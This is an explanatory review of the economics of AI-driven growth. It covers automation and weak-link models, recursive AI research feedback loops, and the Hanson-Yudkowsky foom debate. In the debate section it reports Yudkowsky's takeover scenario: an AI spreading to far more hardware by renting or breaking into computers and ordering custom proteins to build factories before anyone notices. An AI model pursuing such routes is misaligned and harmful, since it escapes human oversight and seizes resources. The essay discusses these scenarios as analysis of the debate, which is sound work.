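With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find runaway growth only if machines do every task in production or in research. Automating all of production makes the growth rate rise without limit, although output stays finite at every date. Automating all of research while people still do production leads to a singularity only if β is below 1, but the American estimates imply a β of about 3 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

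If σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. With β at 3, a singularity requires machines to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both production and research. (Jones has noted on his copy of the chapter that the last step of the published proof is wrong, and that Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof.)

Even with full automation, growth could stay slow if the bottleneck is a law of nature. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power stations improved only modestly over a similar period because physics limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work. Aghion and colleagues also warn that good ideas may run out. If research is slow because there is too much to learn, an AI system could help by reading far more than any scientist, but it couldn't increase the number of discoveries left to make.

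### What machines have contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has mattered in the past. Their draft of 29 March 2026, which they label preliminary, splits the growth of TFP into two parts:

TFP growth = (general progress + people's improvement) + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Total factor productivity in American private business has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. Machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Multiplied by capital's 35% share of income, that lead added about 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. General progress and people's improvement together subtracted about 0.1 points.

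| Sector | TFP growth per year | Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year | Machines' lead, at least | Share of TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
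| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

For the last column, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines improved as they actually did but never took over a new task. In private business, the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would then have become so cheap that almost no income went to them, and further improvement would have added almost nothing. The percentages for individual industries are lower partly because the thought experiment starts in 1987 for them, leaving less time for the loss to build up.

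Jones and Tonetti call the measurement behind these figures "heroic". They asked OpenAI's AI tool Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. It estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

The historical result is very sensitive to those answers. If automation was half as fast as the tool estimated, machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum for software becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their results have already changed between drafts. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised them as showing that automation accounted for around half of past growth.

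### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti connect automation to research. Output funds research, which yields ideas that improve machines. The improved machines take over more tasks and raise output. They set β at 3 and λ at 1, and assume people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year.

The model runs at two speeds. At the slower speed, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business as a whole. At the faster speed, machines throughout the economy have the 9.5-point lead found in the computer industry. Each speed has three possible outcomes, because we can't tell from the past whether machines will be able to do the last few per cent of tasks.

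| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Ending if machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not this century | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Ending if people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
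| Ending if people always keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

At the slower speed, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. At the faster speed, the economy still takes about forty years to reach the explosion, because output depends on the shrinking set of tasks that people do.

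The faster path begins around 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual US rate, so the economy is not already on it. The path describes what would happen if machines everywhere began to improve like computers.

The long-run figure of 19% is fragile. It comes from the formula

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, here 1%, and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and at 1 or above there is no steady rate at all. For the computer industry they get about 2. So the same model can support either side of the debate about the distant future. Its more distinctive prediction is that the next few decades will be unexciting unless machines improve much faster than they have so far.

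A later version, in the slides for Jones's May talk, changes the numbers but not that pattern. The highest growth rate marked on the slower path is 3.0%, compared with 2.9% in the March draft. On the faster path, growth now reaches 13% by 2040.

Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he considers faster growth distinctly possible. In the abstract of the working-paper version of his essay, he adds that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, since damaging one link can break the whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI system that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system. Conversable Economist also highlights the essay's point that AI could bring large health benefits by speeding up medical research, even if total output grows only a little faster.

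Jones has since joined Anthropic while on leave from his university, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, and so has Anton Korinek, whose surveys set out much of the theoretical case for explosive growth. Both now work for a company with a stake in the question. But they published their opposing arguments before joining, and the growth in Jones's slower path is far below the 10–15% that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested.

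### How fast will the last tasks go?

Dominic Coey thinks the model will persuade few people who expect AI to transform the economy, because its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. His *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) lists what the model leaves out.

His strongest objection is that research effort would shift toward the tasks that limit growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In a real economy, a task that slows everything else becomes expensive, and whoever automates it can make a fortune. Inventors therefore have a strong incentive to work on the tasks that change slowest in the model. How much this would help depends on whether those tasks have been slow to automate because few people tried or because they are hard.

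Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti already let capital replace people completely in any task once it is cheap enough, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines can't. If they could do most of those tasks, the pattern of automation since 1950 would be a poor guide to the future. Coey likewise doubts that the parameters for research will stay the same, because AI may help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

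Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Peter McCluskey heard Jones speak and replied on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

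He argues that AI changed in kind about a decade ago, when systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. He cites a chart by the research organisation METR, which shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and claims that the trend will extend to physical work. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, whereas he reads Jones's slower path as implying the 2040s or later. He believes this disagreement explains nearly all of the difference between their growth forecasts.

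The model largely supports his view. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for Φ that depends on σ and on the rate at which machines take over people's remaining tasks. With σ at 0.3 and automation at the historical 1.7% a year, Φ is about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 increases that to 1.3, and doubling the pace of automation increases it to 1.8. Neither the model nor McCluskey's chart can show whether rapid progress in computer-based work will carry over to hospital wards, building sites and classrooms.

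McCluskey adds that people may keep doing tasks such as dementia care without slowing industry. That is true of factory output, but GDP counts what people pay for. If families still want human carers and everything else becomes cheap, care will take a growing share of their spending. Measured growth could then be modest even while the production of machines grew very rapidly.

### A surge despite weak links

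Weak links limit how much automation can eventually raise the level of output, but growth can still be very fast before the economy reaches that limit.

Suppose people always keep tasks that account for 5% of costs, and everything else becomes free. At σ = 0.3, output ends up 3.6 times as large. This would add 2.6 percentage points to annual growth if it took fifty years, 14 if it took ten, and 29 if it took five, which is almost Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this temporary surge, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, concludes that it could happen even if production still needed people.

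In Potlogea and Ho's simulations with Epoch AI's growth model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This is surprising next to Jones and Tonetti's results, since the model also has weak links, but its σ is about 0.6 and the simulated automation is fast. If people did every task at first, then machines took over 30% of them for free within five years and people moved to the rest, output would grow by about 20% a year at that σ and about 11% at a σ of 0.3. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

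Sustaining this kind of growth is much harder than achieving a brief surge. OODA Loop reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100% a year. The table shows what share of today's costs would have to fall to zero for such growth to last ten years, if all the growth came from automation and workers stayed in their old jobs.

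| Growth for ten years | Output after ten years | Share of costs that must become free, σ = 0.5 | Share of costs that must become free, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 61% | 89% |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 93% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 1,024 times | 99.9% | over 99.99999% |

People could keep a good deal of work through a decade of 10% annual growth, but not through a decade of yearly doublings unless the elasticity is much higher than Jones and Tonetti assume.

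Growth depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI. Jones observes that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. In 2005, self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency, and they are still spreading more than twenty years later. Firms can adopt software faster than they can rebuild factories, so AI that does work on a computer may spread more quickly than these examples suggest, but robots may not.

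### Energy, land and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, among them regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and slow automation. They judged most of the nine unlikely to decide the outcome. But they left open how strictly governments will regulate AI, how far physical inputs will hold back production, how quickly automation can happen, and how much superhuman ability is worth.

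Physical inputs can be weak links in the same way as people. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income and their supply is fixed, an unlimited supply of everything else would multiply output by only 20 at σ = 0.5. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in eleven years. Energy is less of a constraint because its supply can grow. Its use could rise by 30% a year for over thirty years before matching the sunlight that reaches the earth's surface. The harder problem would be building power stations, mines and grids at that pace. McCluskey expects that after 2030, limits such as energy will replace human labour as the main constraint on growth.

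*The limits to explosive growth*, Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the historian Ian Morris on resource limits. Morris argues that if the world economy kept growing at 3.5% a year for another century, it would become about 30 times as large, and there aren't enough of the resources it now uses to support that. At 30% a year, it would grow that much in 13 years. Explosive growth could still happen, but people would have about a decade to find and build the substitutes that they would otherwise develop over a century.

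Expensive chips could also slow growth, because AI workers run on them. Heavy demand could push chip prices up, though Epoch AI thinks better technology is very likely to bring them down substantially.

Regulation differs from the other obstacles because a government can create a weak link deliberately. A law might require a person to approve every prescription, sit in every lorry or sign every contract. If such rules covered 5% of costs, they would limit the gain from automating everything else to a factor of 3.6 at σ = 0.3, however capable the machines became. The limit would last only as long as the law did, and countries without such a law would pull ahead of those that kept it.

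## Can AI research that improves AI cause an explosion?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so slow physical tasks hold them back less than they do the rest of the economy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it has many clear measures of success and automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors. The group includes senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

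### When better software speeds up research

Charles Jones's idea production function, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ, can describe this loop if A stands for the efficiency of AI software. Efficiency here means how much research work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, C. If AI does all the research, then research labour L equals C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the function gives

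dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of efficiency is therefore C^λ × A^(λ−β). If the number of chips stays the same, growth accelerates only when λ is greater than β. The condition is weaker in growth theory for an economy that can build more machines, where any positive λ is enough. Here C is fixed, so software improvements alone must make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose λ is 1 and efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every year.

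| β | Time until software is 16 times as efficient | 256 times | 4,096 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1.25 | 5.8 years | 17 years | 40 years |

Each 16-fold gain doubles the growth rate in the top row and halves it in the bottom row. In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after 5.8 years.

Even in the bottom row, automation could bring a large burst of progress. If it suddenly gave a company ten times as much research labour, software efficiency would at first grow ten times as fast, and then its growth would slow. When growth returned to its old rate about five years later, software would be 10,000 times as efficient. The jump in labour could also be much larger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could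 do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

### Is λ greater than β?

The ratio λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, but returns to research seem higher in AI software. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed that high and nothing else limited research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

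*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ/β ratio of 1, which is exactly on the borderline. When technology grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper assumes that AI training efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. It also lists estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in the largest models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in inputs, these would give ratios of 0.8 and 2.1.

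The date of an explosion also depends on the separate values of λ and β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, taken from Chan and colleagues' supplementary material. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity in 17 months. But a λ above 1 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Jones used 0.75 in his simulation of the Industrial Revolution. With that value and the same ratio of λ to β, the explosion would take 31 months.

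### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The estimates of λ/β come from years in which companies bought far more chips and hired more researchers. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

Suppose progress depends on a Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and experiments, and only labour grows as software improves. An explosion then requires λ/β multiplied by labour's weight to exceed 1. If λ/β is 1.4, labour's weight must be more than 71%. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight equals that share, λ/β must be above 3.

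This calculation is too pessimistic if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. That depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

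Past improvements in software may themselves have depended on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that efficiency has improved much more for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. There is a less worrying explanation for the same evidence. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large models.

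Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can produce their own training data in mathematics and coding, because a computer can check their answers. In AI research, they can test whether a change helps. But progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for real-world results.

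### Loops beyond software

The number of chips does not have to stay fixed if AI helps companies design better ones and earn the money to buy them. Davidson and colleagues model this with a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software might improve chip design, for example, and better chips would then speed up software research. They call this the technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, research raises output, which pays for more research.

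Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly gains by 0.8% in software and 0.3% in chip design, and a 1% improvement in chip design raises them by 0.8% in chip design and 0.3% in software. Neither field would accelerate on its own, because its yearly gains would grow more slowly than its level. But if both fields improve by 1%, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. For a larger network, Cunningham and colleagues arrange these percentages in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is greater than 1.

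In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. It doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research, so the result is not a forecast for 2032.

The result also depends on future research being as productive as the recent trend implies, and on progress in one sector helping the others. In the two-field example, reducing the effect of each field on the other from 0.3% to 0.1% lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.9, and growth no longer accelerates. A small amount of automation outside software can therefore make a large difference if the software loop is already close to the threshold.

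Bottlenecks can turn an explosion into a brief spurt. In an example adapted from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, training still needs at least 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. Growth picks up again only if AI starts to improve the other process too. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation keeps reaching new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

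Companies also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that shared improvements can make the whole AI industry's progress self-amplifying even if no single company's is. Measurements from one company could therefore underestimate the strength of the feedback loop.

### Infinite growth or very fast growth?

The formulas so far treat research as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity depends on it.

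Growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity even in a continuous model. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). That time is finite when f(A) is A^1.001 but infinite when f(A) is A × log A, although A still eventually overtakes every exponential in the second case. Ord considers A × log A plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grows.

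When each generation takes time, growth normally doesn't lead to a singularity. If every generation takes a year, for example, only ten fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the decade. A singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit.

| Generation times in years | Added to A in each generation | Result |
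|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | A² | Extremely fast growth, but no singularity |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | A² | Extremely fast growth, but no singularity |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1 | Singularity after 4 years |

The times in the last row come from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his model, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which halves the time they need for the next doubling.

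Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten generation times by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different equations, in which any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use rules out a singularity.

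Ord therefore suggests that an explosion could happen in stages. Growth would accelerate as machines took over research and AI generations became shorter, then settle at a fast exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. In the middle stage, if each generation took one month and made AI 50% better, AI would improve 130-fold in a year. Ord also warns that research at a constant ten times today's speed would produce a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers as an explosion.

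### More researchers or better ones?

The efficiency formula describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord says "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

But the formula may overestimate what a large number of weak researchers can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. It treats this as implausible and distinguishes progress in efficiency, which lets AI do more work on the research tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which increases the share of tasks it can do. More copies won't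 help if there is an essential task that AI still can't do.

Some measures of capability can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. A system that succeeds 99% of the time fails once in 100 tasks, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000. At 100% the number is infinite, but the system has only become fully reliable at one kind of task. He warns that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete has a similar problem.

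### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

AI companies report large increases in the work AI does for them. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight, up from 1% in March. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI cautions that more computing power contributed to such changes and that people still have to steer the work.

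More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Each additional point has required about 15% more computing power, and they assume that 15% more efficient software would have the same effect. With λ/β at 1, maintaining the pace of progress after such a gain requires 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than 15%, progress accelerates on its own.

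The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point.

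They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loop appears to be getting stronger. The margin depends heavily on λ/β. If λ/β is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, and a true fourfold gain would already be enough. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may contribute more per point. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached, and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

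### How late would an observer know?

Li and colleagues ask how soon anyone could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, ideas arrive at random times and each improves AI by the same percentage. If λ/β is above 1, ideas arrive faster and faster. Their formula for the number of ideas an observer has to see is approximately

(12 × z²)^(1/3) / (size of the speed-up per idea)^(2/3)

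where z is 1.64 for a 5% risk of error, and the speed-up is (λ − β) × ln(1 + h) if each idea improves AI by a fraction h.

With the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues' supplement, the explosion comes about 17 months after the start. If each idea improves AI by 1%, the observer needs about 130 ideas, which arrive in about seven months. If each idea improves AI by 10%, the observer needs about 29, but they take 11 months to arrive, which leaves six months before the explosion.

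Real observers would probably need longer. The calculation assumes that they see every useful idea when it arrives and know the original rate of progress, but outsiders mostly see papers and finished models. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't reach a singularity, because the outcome depends on how the process behaves later.

The date of an explosion would also remain uncertain until it happened. With ideas worth 10% each, the typical forecast error is about 14% of the time remaining, whether that is a year or a week. If λ might be only slightly greater than β, the average waiting time is infinite even when an explosion is certain, because some possible values imply extremely long waits. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

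### From better AI to more output

Faster AI progress would not necessarily raise economic growth by much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving itself, so it could advance very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while remaining mediocre at jobs with no clear measure of success.

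Their figures also show how weak the economic loop is at present. Productivity rises by 9% per index point, against a threshold of 15%, so the loop within AI research has a strength of about 0.6. The combined strength of the loops must exceed 1. If extra output improved AI only by paying for more computing power for training, each point would have to raise output by about 6% to make up the difference. At that rate, the 16 points gained since February 2025 would have made the economy about two and a half times as large, whereas world output has been growing by 3.5% a year.

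A single company's budget can grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. Local opposition is already hindering expansion, and led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Even an explosion that went far beyond narrow tasks would mainly supply more cognitive work. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would enlarge the economy by about half at most, and larger gains would require AI to speed up physical work as well. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI would have to wait for scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulators. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system might nevertheless discover methods that let AI learn new jobs from very few examples, which could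 quickly make narrow progress broad.

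## Would an acceleration be sudden, and would one group capture it?

A feedback loop in AI research would begin inside the companies doing the research, before it had much effect on the rest of the economy. Those companies might pull far ahead of everyone else, or the gains might spread as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.

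Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI program, written by people rather than copied from a brain, could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson forecast a transition lasting a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He expected many people to share in the change. A later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, instead presents him as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries.

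### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

Hanson assumes that people forecast badly when they reason from the details of a new case, because small errors pile up, and that they do better with an "outside view", which looks at how similar cases turned out.

His next premise is that self-improving AI should be compared with earlier events that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth of the world's overall capabilities, since it would have the same effect. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he lists the last three such events as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He calls them a "useful if weak" guide and doesn't claim that any law makes such events alike.

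He then argues that early adopters gained a smaller advantage each time, for three reasons:

- People got better at sharing information. When groups can't learn from each other, a better method spreads only as its owners displace everyone else.
- Economies came to depend on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.
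- Each doubling of output took fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, output doubled once in about 9,000 generations under hunting and once in 36 under farming, and it now doubles in less than one. A head start that lasts for part of a doubling therefore leaves less time for one group's descendants to replace another's.

Hanson also cited a small team that tried to pull ahead by improving its own tools. In 1962, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build even better ones. By 1968 he could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without ever becoming dominant. Hanson argues that this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

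The argument about generations may not work for AI, as Hanson partly concedes when he says it is sensitive to how long a generation lasts. A developer can copy a program in minutes, so even a one-week doubling could contain thousands of generations. His conclusion therefore depends on information still leaking and AI developers still needing other firms. A commenter on his post doubted the first condition, since a company can keep its code on its own servers, whereas anyone could inspect a plough or a steam engine. The AI industry of 2026 fits the second condition well, because leading developers still rely on outside investors and chip suppliers.

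### Why Yudkowsky rejects the comparison

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems that resemble many earlier ones, such as estimating how long a project will take. He thinks it fails when the causes change, and that the best anyone can do then is think through the new causes and draw rough conclusions, without numbers.

He gives the example of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times faster did the engineering, he would expect faster progress, however long the old trend had lasted.

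Yudkowsky argues that AI changes the causes of progress because it can redesign itself. Evolution built human brains, and brains built science and machines, but none of those machines rebuilt the brain. He compares the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond, which gives a steady income, and reinvesting it, which gives exponential growth. Human researchers already produce roughly exponential progress, so an AI system that used its progress to improve itself should either grow faster than that or soon run out of improvements. He thinks steady growth between these two outcomes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

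The software models in the previous section partly support him, since they too give steady growth only when λ equals β. But the growth rate can rise or fall slowly when the two are nearly equal, so the mathematics doesn't imply that an explosion would take a week.

Yudkowsky's other arguments for speed come from biology and hardware. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, which suggests that a few late changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI system could spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. He compares this to adding uranium to an atomic pile, where the atoms behave as before but the chain reaction sustains itself once there is enough uranium.

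For a takeover, Yudkowsky's argument requires the system to improve itself quickly and also to turn better thinking into physical power before others notice or catch up. He suggested that it could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to start building its own factories. Hanson replied that this assumes extreme intelligence in a week-old machine that has done nothing visible except order some proteins.

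### How far apart were they?

Hanson calculated that Yudkowsky's scenario required sixty doublings of capability within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that an AI system might take years to reach the critical point, and that even a two-year explosion would be fast enough for his argument. Sixty doublings would take between 14 months and five years at Hanson's forecast rate of one every week to every month. Their estimates of speed therefore overlap, and they mainly dispute whether a single project could grow that much while everyone else did not. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI system after one year of a two-year explosion, they would have another year to destroy it.

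Each also attacked the other's use of history. Yudkowsky thought it strange to predict a one-month doubling time whatever the next big invention was. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. For self-improving AI, he thought a month could be much too slow. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average over all the inventions that might come next.

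Hanson in turn looked for signs that changes to the designer had mattered most in the past. He argued that, on Yudkowsky's theory, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little support for this in the fossil record, and farming seemed to have led to writing, not the other way round. Yudkowsky objected that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. If wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more food, their population may shrink.

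Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis" because each side can always find another set of past cases. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he cites someone who dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson answers that he would use categories that a community of researchers has already tested on real problems, which for broad growth are the categories of growth economics. He adds that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years but growth jumped only three times, so he needs a special reason to think that self-redesign would cause a fourth jump.

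Hanson and Yudkowsky both had very few cases to work with. We can't tell from Hanson's three events how equally a fourth would spread its gains, and he put the chance that his series would not continue as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky's main precedents are the origin of life and the arrival of humans, and neither involved rivals who could read about an invention and copy it.

AI has since developed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software. Today's leading developers instead use enormous numbers of chips and train their systems on vast amounts of human text. This favours Hanson, who stressed how much knowledge a mind needs, over Yudkowsky, who expected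 a few deep insights to matter most. But Hanson also expected brain emulations to arrive first, and Yudkowsky has said that AI in the 2010s became capable and general much sooner than the view he had defended implied. The evidence makes a takeover by a small, unnoticed team less likely, but one of the large companies could still pull ahead.

### What does extra thinking buy?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates his case in terms closer to economics. It concerns the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build better minds or faster computers. If each unit of thinking leads to 0.8 further units, one unit grows to a total of five and the process stops. If each leads to 1.2, the total keeps growing until the returns fall.

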